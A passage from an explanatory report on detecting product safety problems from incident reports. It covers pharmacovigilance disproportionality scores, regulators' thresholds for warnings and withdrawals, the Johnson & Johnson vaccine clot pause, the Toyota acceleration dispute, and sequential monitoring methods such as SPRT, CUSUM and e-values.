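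The precision figures are probably too low, because the tests counted an alert as false if the reaction was not on the reference list, and some of those reactions may have been real but unrecognised. More seriously, all these tests use well-known reactions. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* warns that good results on these may not carry over to new reactions, because people report known and new reactions differently. For instance, a doctor who has read about a side effect on the label is more likely to recognise and report it.

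Candore and colleagues also found that precision falls over a product's life, whichever rule the regulator uses. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* attributes this to growing numbers of varied reports, wider and off-label use, and publicity. Another likely reason is that real reactions tend to trigger alerts early, so a larger share of later alerts is false. The fall in precision supports EMA's practice of requiring more reports for older drugs, though a harm that takes ten years to develop would also first appear when the drug is old.

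### How much earlier the alerts come

EMA's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) provides the best evidence that screening saves time. It applied a rule based on the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) to old reports, requiring at least three reports and a lower confidence bound above 1 for the ratio. Between September 2003 and March 2007, companies added 532 reactions to the official information for 191 medicines, and EMA counted 405 of these as important medical events.

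The rule would have flagged 217 of the 405 reactions before anyone raised them by other means, on average 2.45 years earlier. It would have flagged another 79 too late to help and missed the remaining 109 during the study. It produced 1,561 alerts that needed evaluation, or 7.2 for each reaction caught early.

The study shows that the information was in the database earlier, but not that patients would have been warned 2.45 years earlier. Evaluating seven alerts for each real one would seem worthwhile if it gave more than two years' warning of a serious reaction, but the 2.45 years is an average over the successes only. Staff would also have had to pick out the 217 real alerts from the 1,561 without knowing which they were, and a reviewer who read three thin reports in 2004 might reasonably have decided to wait for more. EMA concluded that screening should supplement older methods, such as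 reading case reports, rather than replace them.

The workload is heavier in practice. Candore compared EMA's previous screening method with a new one that combined statistical rules with lists of serious events. The number of highlighted drug-reaction pairs fell from 134,396 to 74,707, while the number of validated signals rose from three to seven. Even the new method highlighted more than 10,000 pairs for each validated signal, though many would have been reactions already on the label. The fall in workload is impressive, but the rise in validated signals could easily be chance.

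Later tests have not found a clearly better score. *Statistical Signal Detection Algorithm in Safety Data*, which tested methods on the drug company Biogen's own data, again found that no method was consistently best and that the choice of cut-offs affected the results.

Some researchers have turned to health records, which show how many people took a drug and did not suffer the event. Coste, Wong and colleagues reviewed 101 papers on this approach in *Methods for drug safety signal detection using routinely collected observational electronic health care data* (2022) and found no method that was best for all drugs and harms. Several of the papers measured how often a method ranked a real reaction above a false one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the average scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.81 in the main comparisons. The IC, applied to health records, was among the worst. Some of the best methods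 compared the same patient's time on and off a drug, which removes the effect of lasting differences between patients. But only 25 of the papers tested performance, and few of those reported results separately for different drugs and harms.

### Papers that count the same reports four times

The FDA publishes its drug reports, so anyone can calculate these scores. Many papers calculate all four for one drug and list the events that pass. *Post-marketing safety surveillance and signal characterization of the novel dissociative steroid Vamorolone*, for example, studied a muscular dystrophy drug that had been on the market for two years, and accepted an event only if it passed all four scores. *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders* also used all four scores, but required a PRR and ROR of at least 3, and called an event that passed all four a "high-confidence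 signal".

Agreement between the four scores is much weaker evidence than agreement between four independent tests, because all four are calculated from the same two-by-two table. If publicity has inflated A, it has inflated every score. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, a response to a guideline on how to write up such studies, similarly argues that the scores are "more or less conceptually similar", so better detection may need quite different methods. Requiring all four to pass is the same as using whichever is strictest for a given pair. In the worked example, four reports would be rejected because of the IC, and the analyst could have reached the same result by calculating the IC alone.

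The bone study also looked for the same associations in VigiAccess, the public view of the World Health Organization (WHO) database. This is a better check, but the WHO database includes US reports, so the same patient may appear in both databases.

The choice of cut-offs is another weakness. An analyst who can choose a PRR cut-off of 2 or 3, one database or another, and all reports or a subgroup has many chances to find the expected result. CIOMS warned in 2010 against fitting an analysis to what the analyst expects. Stating the rule before looking at the data would help, and EMA's guideline asks regulators and companies to do this as far as possible.

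Some of the papers do describe their results as hypotheses. The hair-loss study states that its ratios don't estimate how often a harm occurs or how risky one drug is compared with another. A regulator can use such a paper as a reason to read the reports, but should not count it as a second piece of evidence if the regulator's own computer has already raised an alert from the same data.

### From an alert to a warning

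Suppose the drug in the worked example is new, the event is liver failure, and the fourth report has just arrived. In the European Union, EMA lists the steps after detection as validation, confirmation, analysis and prioritisation, assessment, and a recommendation for action.

To validate the signal, a reviewer reads the four reports and checks whether the liver failed after the patient started the drug, whether the patient was taking anything else that damages the liver, and whether the label already lists the reaction. A report is especially informative if the problem went away when the patient stopped the drug and came back when the patient restarted it. If the reports still suggest a new link, the signal is valid. A country that leads the monitoring of the drug, or a designated member of EMA's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee, then decides whether to confirm it.

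The committee prioritises and assesses confirmed signals, according to EMA's *Signal management*. It can ask the company for trial data or an analysis of the company's own reports, keep the issue under routine monitoring, or recommend a change to the product information. Under the EU's guideline on product information, a reaction belongs in that information if, after thorough assessment, a causal link is "at least a reasonable possibility".

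In the United States, the FDA screens its own database and publishes a list of potential signals every quarter. Listing a drug doesn't mean the FDA has concluded that the drug causes the harm. Under section 505(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the agency can order the company to study a signal of a serious risk, but only if it determines that reports and its own monitoring of health data won't be enough to assess the risk.

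Under the US labelling regulation, 21 CFR 201.57, a company must add a warning about a clinically significant hazard as soon as there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association", even if nobody has definitely established that the drug causes it. The company can usually strengthen a warning without waiting for the FDA's approval. If it doesn't, the FDA can notify it of new safety information that belongs on the label, discuss the wording with it and finally order the change.

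Neither the European nor the American test sets a numerical threshold. A PRR of 4 is not "reasonable evidence" by itself, because publicity, duplicate reports or chance could produce it. Even a PRR of 40 might not be enough if the drug's users already had liver disease. But regulators can still issue a warning when the PRR is only 1.5 if a trial has shown that the drug damages the liver. The PRR determines only whether a reviewer investigates. Regulators then decide based on the details of the cases, trials, health records, and whether the drug could plausibly cause the harm.

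This explains why the EMA can accept a rule whose alerts are wrong more than 80% of the time. A false alert takes a reviewer some hours to check and need not affect the company or any patient. If the regulator added a warning to the drug's label for each alert, most of the warnings would be false, and doctors would soon stop reading them.

### What it takes to withdraw a drug

Before withdrawing a drug, a regulator must establish the harm and weigh it against the drug's benefit. Under Article 116 of Directive 2001/83/EC, European authorities must suspend, revoke or vary the authorisation of a medicine if they consider the medicine harmful, if it lacks therapeutic efficacy or if its risks outweigh its benefits. The same evidence of liver failure could therefore justify withdrawing a headache pill but only adding a warning to a drug for an otherwise fatal cancer.

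In the United States, section 505(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gives the FDA two main safety grounds for withdrawing a drug's approval. The first is that experience or scientific data show the drug to be unsafe under its approved conditions of use. The second is that new evidence, taken together with what was known at approval, means the drug is no longer "shown to be safe". The second ground matters for rare harms because the FDA doesn't have to prove that the drug is dangerous, only that the evidence no longer shows it to be safe. The company had to show that the drug was safe to get it approved, whereas a carmaker doesn't have to prove to NHTSA that its cars are free of defects before selling them.

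The FDA must give the company notice and the opportunity for a hearing before it withdraws approval, which can take years if the company contests the withdrawal. Companies usually withdraw the drug themselves before the FDA forces them to. If a drug poses an imminent hazard to public health, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend approval immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. The government used this power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood.

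## When are a few cases, or one, enough?

A screening rule that requires three reports raises no alert about the first two, however informative they are. Most single reports aren't informative. If a patient has a heart attack a week after starting a pill, nobody can tell from that case alone whether the pill caused it, because people also have heart attacks without taking the pill. But some injuries could hardly have come from anything but the product, and one careful account of such an injury can be better evidence than a hundred ordinary reports.

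### Injuries that identify their cause

*Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence* (Aronson and Hauben, 2006) describes four kinds of drug reaction that a single well-documented case can establish, and compares each to evidence of a crime.

| What the case shows | Example | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The injury consists of the drug | A urinary stone made mostly of triamterene, a drug that increases urine flow | Catching the suspect red-handed |
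| The place or pattern of the injury points to the drug | Mouth ulcers where somebody applied aspirin | Seeing the suspect commit the crime |
| A test reproduces the reaction | Skin that reacts to the drug under ultraviolet light, but not to the drug or the light alone | Recreating the crime scene |
| The product infected the patient | The same microbe in the patient and in a contaminated batch | Finding the suspect's DNA |

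A kidney stone with only a little triamterene in it may have formed for other reasons and picked up the drug later, so a small amount doesn't prove that the drug caused the stone.

None of the four depends on timing or on comparison with other patients. But as Aronson and Hauben acknowledge, a definitive case doesn't show how often the reaction happens. Such a case could justify a warning, but a regulator deciding whether to withdraw the drug would still need some idea of the frequency to weigh the harm against the benefit.

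### How investigators judge an ordinary case

Few reports include physical evidence as direct as a stone made of the drug. For the rest, FDA's *Good Pharmacovigilance Practices and Pharmacoepidemiologic Assessment* (2005) recommends much the same checks that EMA's reviewers make when they validate a signal: timing, other possible causes, and the effects of stopping and restarting the drug. The time between taking the drug and the harm has to be plausible, which might mean days for an allergic reaction but years for a cancer. The investigator also asks whether the harm fits the drug's known effects.

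A widely used World Health Organization scale sorts cases by how likely a causal link is. According to *Revised World Health Organization (WHO)’s causality assessment of adverse events following immunization*, a case in which the event followed vaccination within a plausible time is "probable" if nothing else explains the event and "possible" if something else might.

The most useful answers are often missing. *Magnitude, Preventability, and Determinants of Adverse Drug Reactions Among Hospitalized Obstetric Patients* (2026) assessed 52 reactions in an Ethiopian hospital. In 28 of them, staff didn't know whether stopping the drug had helped, and in 41 they didn't know whether restarting it brought the reaction back. They classed the drug as a possible cause of 33 reactions and a doubtful cause of 18. Restarting the drug is the best test of whether it caused the reaction, but doctors have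 good reason not to do that when it may have nearly killed someone.

The FDA guidance says that investigators can rarely be very certain what caused any one case. It still accepts that a single well-documented report can be a signal, particularly if the harm returned when the patient restarted the drug or is extremely rare in people not taking it.

EMA applies the same reasoning in advance through its list of designated medical events. Staff review reports of these events whatever the statistics show. EMA explains that some conditions, such as the skin reaction toxic epidermal necrolysis, are so often caused by medicines that any report of one is suspicious. According to EMA, the list leaves out conditions that are common in the general population because a report of one would be weak evidence that the medicine caused it.

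A death is a much weaker reason to suspect a drug, because people die of many causes. It makes the case more important if the drug was responsible, but EMA's guideline warns that giving priority to every fatal report may produce many false alerts.

### Six clots after 6.86 million doses

American regulators authorised the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine in late February 2021. By 12 April they had reports of six women who had both a clot in the veins that drain the brain (cerebral venous sinus thrombosis) and a low count of platelets, the blood cells that help form clots. One of the women had died. The next day the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing use of the vaccine (Schuchat and Marks, 2021, *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine*).

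Six cases in 6.86 million doses is 0.87 per million. To judge whether that was unusual, the CDC estimated how many clots it should have expected among women aged 20 to 50, who had received 1,402,712 doses. Vaccination had been under way for 41 days, so the average woman had had about half that time, or 5.6% of a year, in which to develop a clot. If one person in 100,000 normally gets this clot each year, the calculation is:

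1,402,712 × (1 ÷ 100,000) × 5.6% ≈ 0.79 expected cases

Estimates of the normal rate varied, and Shimabukuro (2021), in *Reports of cerebral venous sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia after Janssen COVID-19 vaccine*, gave results for four of them:

| Normal yearly rate per 100,000 | Expected cases | Six cases divided by expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 15.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.79 | 7.6 |
| 1.5 | 1.18 | 5.1 |
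| 2.0 | 1.58 | 3.8 |

Even at the highest rate, chance would produce six or more cases only about 0.6% of the time. But the analysis was "relatively crude", as Shimabukuro said in remarks reported in Healio's *CDC advisory group says it needs more info on J&J vaccine* (2021). The youngest patient was 18, so the six cases included at least one woman outside the age group. In Johnson & Johnson's own data, the normal rate for women aged 18 to 34 was 2.64 per 100,000, higher than any rate in the table.

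The choice of age group is a bigger problem. Every known case was in a young or middle-aged woman, and comparing only such women makes the excess look larger. The same method applied to all 6.86 million doses gives between 1.9 and 7.7 expected clots, and six would not be unusual if the expected number were at the top of that range.

So the number of cases alone was ambiguous, but the women's low platelet counts made the signal clear. A normal count is at least 150,000 per microlitre, and four of the six women had fewer than 20,000. People with so few platelets usually bleed too easily, so clots were unexpected. In Rev's *FDA, CDC Press Conference on Pause of Johnson & Johnson Vaccine Transcript* (2021), a reporter asked how six events could be a signal. The FDA's Peter Marks answered that the clot and the low platelets could each occur separately, but that "their occurrence together" made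 a pattern.

Describing the harm more precisely can greatly reduce the number of cases expected by chance. In a later study, M3 India's *Frequency of thrombocytopenia and platelet factor 4/heparin antibodies* (2021), 8.4% of 865 patients who had the clot before the pandemic had low platelets. At that rate, only about 0.65 of the 7.7 clots expected among all recipients would come with low platelets, a twelvefold reduction that required no new reports. Chance would produce six or more such cases about once in 17,000 tries.

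Doctors who had read about similar cases in Europe may have been more likely to report this combination. But they used the same system to report problems after the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, and it held no such case after 182 million doses. At the Johnson & Johnson rate there would have been about 160. (A separate monitoring system had found no cases among 113,000 Johnson & Johnson doses, but it should have expected only a tenth of a case, so this proved nothing.)

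There was also a plausible mechanism. Investigators couldn't stop or restart a single injection, so they relied on blood tests. All five women tested were positive for antibodies to platelet factor 4, a protein that platelets release. Lee (2021), in *COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Technical (VaST) Subgroup Assessment*, noted the same antibodies in European patients who had received AstraZeneca's vaccine, which also uses a modified adenovirus. Marks still described an immune reaction against platelets as speculation. Researchers later identified the antibodies as the cause (Wittstock, Cantré and colleagues, 2024, *An anti-PF4 antibody-related disorder with cerebral venous sinus thrombosis and thrombocytopenia*).

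The agencies had another reason to hurry. Doctors usually treat clots with heparin, which could be dangerous for these patients, and four of the six had received it. That was a strong reason to warn doctors immediately, but a weaker reason to pause vaccination. The pause was only a recommendation, and Marks said the FDA would not stop a doctor and patient who decided to go ahead.

### What ten more days revealed

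The agencies lifted the pause on 23 April. By then they knew of 15 cases in 7.98 million doses, including three deaths, according to MacNeil, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*. Three of the 15 had clots only in other parts of the body. Thirteen were women aged 18 to 49, so the agencies could now compare benefit and risk by age. They estimated the effects of a million doses over one month:

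| Per million doses | Women aged 18–49 | Women aged 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of clots with low platelets | 7 | 1 |
| COVID-19 hospital admissions prevented | 297 | 2,454 |
| COVID-19 deaths prevented | 6 | 394 |

For older women, the vaccine's benefits far outweighed its risks. For younger women, if a fifth of the seven cases were fatal, as among the first 15 cases, the vaccine would cause one or two deaths and prevent six. But this compares the vaccine with no vaccine, and a young woman who could get Pfizer's or Moderna's instead had little reason to accept the risk.

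The CDC's advisers voted 10–4 to resume vaccinating all adults, with a new warning about clots. The four dissenters wanted stronger language about women under 50. Oliver (2021) reported 54 cases by the end of August, or 3.83 per million doses. That is more than four times the rate in April, though the August figure also includes clots outside the brain. The first six cases were enough to show the problem was real, but gave a poor estimate of how common it was.

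### Toyota: many complaints and no agreed cause

Toyota drivers had been complaining notably more often of cars accelerating on their own, according to the National Academies' *Review of NHTSA Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration*. Some people suspected the electronic throttle, in which software controls how far the throttle opens. Congress asked for a study, and the Transportation Department spent ten months on it with help from NASA engineers. They examined nine cars whose owners had complained, reviewed 280,000 lines of code and bombarded vehicles with electromagnetic radiation, according to *NHTSA, NASA Find No Fault in Toyota Electronics*.

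In February 2011 the government announced that it had found only two causes, sticking pedals and trapped pedals, both of them mechanical. The Associated Press (2011) reported that Toyota had already recalled cars for both. IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* quotes Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood as saying there was "no electronic-based cause" for the high-speed cases.

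NASA's finding was narrower. Its engineers found no evidence of an electronic cause but did not rule one out, as the software safety researcher Koopman (2014) points out. Tests are bad at catching rare faults. If a fault occurred on average once per million hours of driving, running nine cars day and night for ten months would have about a 6% chance of producing it, while a million cars driven for an hour a day would produce it about once a day. NASA's review of the code could have been better than testing at finding such a fault, but only if the engineers had correct information about the hardware.

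Michael Barr, an expert who examined Toyota's source code for people suing the company, argued that NASA had wrongly believed the main chip's memory could detect and correct errors (Barr, 2013). According to Koopman, NASA also did not examine the software on a second chip that monitored the first. In Barr's account, a corrupted bit of memory could stop "Task X", the part of the program that set the throttle, and leave the throttle open. In 2013 a jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages over a crash in a 2005 Camry. Truthout's *Why Toyota Is Settling Its Sudden Acceleration Cases* reports that Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages.

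Others disputed Barr's theory. The monitor chip was supposed to close the throttle about 200 milliseconds after a driver pressed or released the brake. Barr replied that this would not help a driver who was already braking when the task died. According to a 2016 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, the throttle would already have been at idle if the driver's foot was on the brake. Barr's alternative version of the theory needed a second memory error that set the throttle to a large value.

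The car's records could not settle the argument. In *More on Bookout-Schwarz/Toyota*, a contributor to a system safety mailing list wrote that Task X also recorded the crash data. If so, the disputed failure would also have stopped the recording. A civil jury needs only to find a claim more likely true than not. Barr's evidence better supports the conclusion that the software could fail dangerously than the conclusion that it caused this crash.

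### Three conditions

A large number of cases helps a regulator in three ways. It can show that a harm is more common than it would be without the product, it makes coincidences in individual cases matter less, and it suggests that the problem isn't confined to one faulty unit. A few cases can be enough if other evidence does the same work, which requires three conditions:

| Condition | Johnson & Johnson vaccine | Toyota |
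|---|---|---|
| The harm hardly ever happens otherwise | Met for the clot with low platelets, but not clearly for the clot alone | Not met: trapped pedals, or a driver pressing the wrong one, can lead to the same complaint |
| Somebody can trace how the product caused it | Partly met in April 2021, from the antibodies; met later | Not met: Barr described a possible path, but no record showed that the car had followed it |
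| The cause is probably present in other units | Met: every dose used the same adenovirus, though the risk was much higher for younger women | Met if the fault was real, because cars of the same model ran the same software |

When a harm is very unusual, regulators can act with less certainty about its mechanism, as the agencies did when they paused the vaccine. They can also act on a few cases of a common harm if the mechanism is well traced. For example, a robotaxi's logs can show that software caused a collision, no matter how often human drivers have similar ones. The twelve known ruptures of DTN60DB inflators met all three conditions, so NHTSA could act without knowing how many of the inflators were in use.

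To act against a whole product, however, a regulator always needs the third condition to be met. Suppose a patient's infection matches a microbe in one vial of a drug. The match proves what infected the patient, but if a nurse contaminated the vial after opening it, other patients are in no danger from the drug. If the contamination happened at the factory, the regulator should recall the batch. ARC was arguing that this condition wasn't met when it called its inflators' ruptures "one-off" anomalies.

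The conditions concern whether a few cases can prove that a product caused harm. A regulator can open an inquiry without meeting them, and the volume of complaints about Toyota was a good reason to open one. A regulator can also sometimes act on a hazard without settling what caused past crashes. Under the view of software defects that NHTSA published in 2016, unprotected memory that could leave a throttle open might itself be grounds for a recall, even if every driver who complained had pressed the wrong pedal.

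## How can reports be tested as they arrive?

Few failures leave evidence as distinctive as a clot with low platelets, so regulators usually have to count reports until there are enough to distinguish a real problem from chance. They will want to check the count every week instead of waiting a year, but repeating an ordinary statistical test every week will eventually produce a false alarm about a harmless product.

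An ordinary test at the 5% level has a one in twenty chance of a false alarm if the analyst runs it once, on an amount of data fixed in advance. Each time the analyst repeats the test as data arrive, that chance rises. In the standard textbook case, with equal batches of normally distributed data and a two-sided test, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five looks, 19% after ten and 32% after fifty. If the testing never ends, a false alarm is certain, because the running total for a harmless product fluctuates at random and eventually passes any fixed number of standard deviations from its expected value.

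### Wald's test

In the 1940s the mathematician Abraham Wald devised the sequential probability ratio test, which lets factory inspectors assess the results after every item. To use it, a regulator first chooses a tolerable failure rate and an unacceptable one, say one and three serious failures per million uses. It then chooses how often it is willing to be wrong, which should depend on how serious each mistake would be. Suppose it accepts a 5% chance of acting against a product with the tolerable rate and a 10% chance of clearing one with the unacceptable rate.

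After T million uses and k failures, the regulator asks how much better the unacceptable rate explains the data than the tolerable one. If failures are independent, the probability of exactly k failures is e^(−T) × T^k ÷ k! at the tolerable rate and e^(−3T) × (3T)^k ÷ k! at the unacceptable rate. Dividing the second by the first and taking the logarithm gives the score:

score = k ln 3 − 2T

Each failure adds about 1.10 to the score, and each million uses subtracts 2. The two error rates set the limits:

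act if the score reaches ln(0.90 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 2.89

clear the product if the score falls to ln(0.10 ÷ 0.95) ≈ −2.25

The regulator keeps counting while the score is between the limits. Five failures in the first million uses give a score of 3.49, so the regulator acts, whereas four would give 2.39 and it would wait.

| Failures so far | Act if they all came within (million uses) | Clear if there are no more by (million uses) |
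|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 1.13 |
| 1 | Never | 1.67 |
| 2 | Never | 2.22 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 2.77 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 3.32 |
| 5 | 1.30 | 3.87 |

A test with the same error rates as Wald's that checks the data only once, at the end, would need about 3.9 million uses. Wald's test needs roughly two million on average if the true rate is one or three per million, though it can need more for rates in between. A chatbot with a billion conversations a week reaches two million in about 20 minutes.

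### If users report one failure in ten

The calculation above assumes that the regulator hears about every failure. If users report only one failure in ten, a product with the unacceptable rate produces 0.3 reports per million uses. A regulator that takes the number of reports as the number of failures would clear the product almost every time. There is a 71% chance of no reports in the first 1.13 million uses, and the score would reach the upper limit less than once in 2,000 times.

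If the regulator knows that one in ten failures is reported, it can test 0.1 reports per million uses against 0.3, and the score becomes k ln 3 − 0.2T. The test then needs ten times as much use, so the regulator can clear a product with no reports after 11.3 million uses.

It is a bigger problem if the share of failures that users report changes. Suppose news coverage leads users to report three in ten failures instead of one in ten. A product with the tolerable failure rate now produces 0.3 reports per million, which is what the regulator expects from a product with the unacceptable rate, and the test will indicate that action is needed about 90% of the time. More data won't help, so the regulator has to find out separately what share of failures people report, for instance by checking a random sample of uses.

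### How vaccine monitors adapted the test

The result of Wald's test can also depend on which unacceptable rate the regulator chooses. If the true rate is 1.5 per million, a test of one per million against three will usually clear the product, but a test of one against 1.5 will usually indicate that action is needed. Researchers ran into this problem in the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network that lets the CDC monitor patients of several large American health plans. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, recalls that they tested a new childhood vaccine for a 20% increase in risk and for a doubling, and got opposite answers from the same data.

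Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician on the project, developed a version called maxSPRT that doesn't require the choice. It compares "no increase in risk" with whatever increase fits the data best. If doctors record c cases when μ were expected, and c is larger than μ, the score is:

score = c × ln(c ÷ μ) − (c − μ)

Otherwise the score is zero. The analyst chooses the false-alarm rate and a maximum length of surveillance, and a simulation gives the limit.

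*Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events* (Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues, 2007) applied the method to a meningococcal vaccine for adolescents. For low platelet counts, the score needed for an alarm was 2.86. One case in week 12 gave a score of 1.58, and a second case that week would have raised it to 4.45, triggering the alarm. By week 106 there had been two cases, but 0.73 cases were expected by then, so the score was only 0.74.

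Unlike Wald's test, maxSPRT has no lower limit at which the regulator clears a product. If there is no alarm, surveillance simply ends, and the lack of an alarm may mean little. By September 2006, doctors and others had reported 15 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, in adolescents after the meningococcal vaccine. The Datalink found none after about 118,000 vaccinations, and Davis credits this finding with reassuring federal agencies. But only about 0.2 cases would be expected at the normal rate. Even if the vaccine had made the syndrome five times as common, there would have been a 39% chance of seeing none.

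The Datalink's clearest success involved a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. Monitoring showed more seizures than expected, mostly fever-related and peaking seven to ten days after the injection. Children who received the combined vaccine had about twice the risk of those who received the chickenpox vaccine separately (ratio 1.98, 95% interval 1.43 to 2.73). Further analysis confirmed the increase, and the CDC recommended separate injections for the first dose in children aged 12 to 47 months unless parents preferred the combination.

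That was the only one of ten signals in three years to hold up. Investigators found that the other nine were spurious. Yih, Fireman and colleagues (2011) concluded that some causes of these false alarms were preventable but that others would be unavoidable in any such system. The causes included poor estimates of background rates, changes in how doctors coded diagnoses, and unsuitable comparison groups. A 5% false-alarm rate accounts only for false alarms that arise by chance, so it doesn't protect a regulator from these other problems.

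Davis describes one such error from the project's trial runs, which used Wald's original test on old records. A new whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause more seizures than the one it replaced, although studies before approval had suggested the opposite. Health plans had probably become better at recording seizures, which made the newer vaccine look worse. Once the researchers adjusted for this trend, the newer vaccine had the lower risk.

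It is sometimes hard to tell whether a signal was false. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025), a review by Pfizer staff, mentions a fivefold increase in Guillain-Barré syndrome soon after the launch of the shingles vaccine Shingrix. The increase didn't last. It may have been due to chance or to higher risk among early recipients, but its disappearance doesn't rule out a smaller real effect.

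"Real-time" monitoring can also be slow. According to Gandhi and colleagues, some Datalink studies waited 12 weeks for complete records. Lieu and colleagues ran maxSPRT on old data about RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine that left the market in 1999 after reports of bowel obstruction in infants. The test would have raised an alarm in May 1999, about when spontaneous reports were starting to reveal the problem anyway.

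The method has worked on medicines too. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a test of maxSPRT on the records of about eight million people. The method detected the known risks of four out of five drugs and raised no alarm about two harmless ones.

### When an update makes a safe product dangerous

Wald's test assumes a constant failure rate, but a software update can change the rate suddenly. Suppose a regulator keeps adding to the score and never stops the test to clear the product. After ten million uses at the tolerable rate, the score will be around −9. If an update then triples the failure rate, the score will take about nine million more uses to reach the upper limit, because the earlier good record offsets the new failures.

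Control charts are designed to test reports as they arrive. The simplest kind plots the number of failures each week and raises an alarm if one week's count is more than three standard deviations above normal. If ten failures a week are normal, the alarm comes at 20. A false alarm then occurs about once in 290 weeks, and a doubling of the rate takes about two weeks to detect. But a rise to 15 a week takes about eight weeks on average, because a run of moderately bad weeks doesn't trigger the alarm.

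The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, adds those weeks together. In the example, it uses Wald's score, except that the score never falls below zero. A long safe record therefore can't offset later failures, and the chart detects a tripled rate after about two million uses, however long that record is.

Since monitoring never ends, false alarms are bound to happen, and the regulator has to decide how often it can accept them. Quickest-change detection is the branch of statistics concerned with detecting a change with the shortest delay for a given average time between false alarms. If the rates before and after the change are known, the CUSUM method has the shortest worst-case delay.

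At a billion conversations a week, a CUSUM with a limit of 2.89 would raise a false alarm every few hours. Raising the limit to 11 would cut false alarms to less than one a year, and the chart would still detect a tripling of the failure rate after about eight million conversations, which would take under an hour and a half. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 1.8 million conversations to the delay. A company that can recognise failures in its own logs can therefore have both few false alarms and a short delay.

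### Evidence that stays valid whenever one stops

Wald's limits depend on a plan made in advance, but an inquiry may stop because the budget runs out, or continue because a journalist asks about it. E-values measure evidence in a way that allows for such unplanned changes.

An e-value is the money a bettor would have after starting with $1 and betting against the claim that a product is safe, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If the product is safe, the bets make no profit on average, and Ville's inequality shows that the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. A regulator that acts at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however often it checks the total and whatever its reason for stopping.

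The ratio behind Wald's score is an e-value. Five failures in the first million uses turn a $1 bet into 3⁵ × e⁻², or about $33, which is more than the $20 needed to act. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a company can still keep the evidence from reaching $20 by stopping data collection after a good month.

### Who is over-represented among the reports?

The tests described so far need a count of uses or an expected number of cases, which regulators often lack. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose a test that needs only the make-up of the user population. It checks whether a group files a larger share of the reports than would be expected from its share of users. Like disproportionality analysis, it compares shares, but between groups of people using one system rather than between drugs.

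A group can be over-represented because it suffers more harm or because it reports more readily:

share of reports ÷ share of users = relative risk × relative reporting

A group's relative risk is its rate of harm divided by the average rate. Its relative reporting is its number of reports per harm divided by the average number. If the test shows that the group's share of reports is at least β times its share of users, and the regulator assumes that its relative reporting is at most b, then its relative risk must be at least β ÷ b. For example, if β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, the group suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often as average.

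The regulator can't learn b from the reports. Dai and colleagues also derive a limit on the group's absolute rate of harm, but the derivation requires assumptions about how often harmed and unharmed people file reports.

The paper compares three ways of testing the shares as reports arrive. Two track how far a group's count exceeds its expected value, and the third uses e-values. Suppose a group makes up 10% of users and β is 2, so the test asks whether the group files more than 20% of reports. One possible bet multiplies the money by 1.8 when a report comes from the group and by 0.8 when it doesn't. If the group's share is exactly 20%, the bet breaks even on average. If the share is 50%, the money grows by about 20% per report. The paper's method adjusts the size of the bet as reports arrive. Testing many groups at once requires a higher threshold, so with 29 groups and a 10% false-alarm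 rate, the money must grow from $1 to $290.

The vaccine example uses American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Dai and colleagues set β at 2 on the assumption that no group files mistaken reports at more than twice the overall reporting rate. They then ran the tests on the reports in the order in which they had arrived in 2021:

| Test | Reports needed to flag men aged 18–29 | Reports needed to flag boys aged 12–17 |
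|---|---|---|
| Count, with an approximate guarantee | 34 (22 February) | 256 (10 May) |
| Count, with an exact guarantee | 69 (28 March) | 530 (30 May) |
| E-value | 61 (23 March) | 241 (8 May) |

The boys were flagged later, partly because the vaccine was not authorised for ages 12 to 15 until May. With β raised to 3, the e-value test needed 80 reports to flag the young men.

These are small numbers of reports, but the researchers knew in advance to look at myocarditis. They suggest that a regulator could have learned to do the same from early case studies. A more serious objection is that young men get myocarditis more often than most people even without a vaccine, so they would also be over-represented among reports of coincidental cases. By late March, regulators could have used the test to identify which patients to study, but they would still have needed the background rate for young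 men to show that the vaccine was responsible.

The mortgage example is a harder trial, because the true answer is known. It uses 2019 applications to three of the largest American lenders and counts a harm when a lender rejects someone whose debts are low relative to income. There were no real reports, so Dai and colleagues simulated them and tested 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. The e-value test gave these averages over 100 runs:

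| Who reports most | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of first group flagged, β = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| All rejected applicants equally | 519 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Rejected applicants with poor finances | 403 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

(In the top row, one run at β = 1.8 had not raised an alarm after 40,000 reports.)

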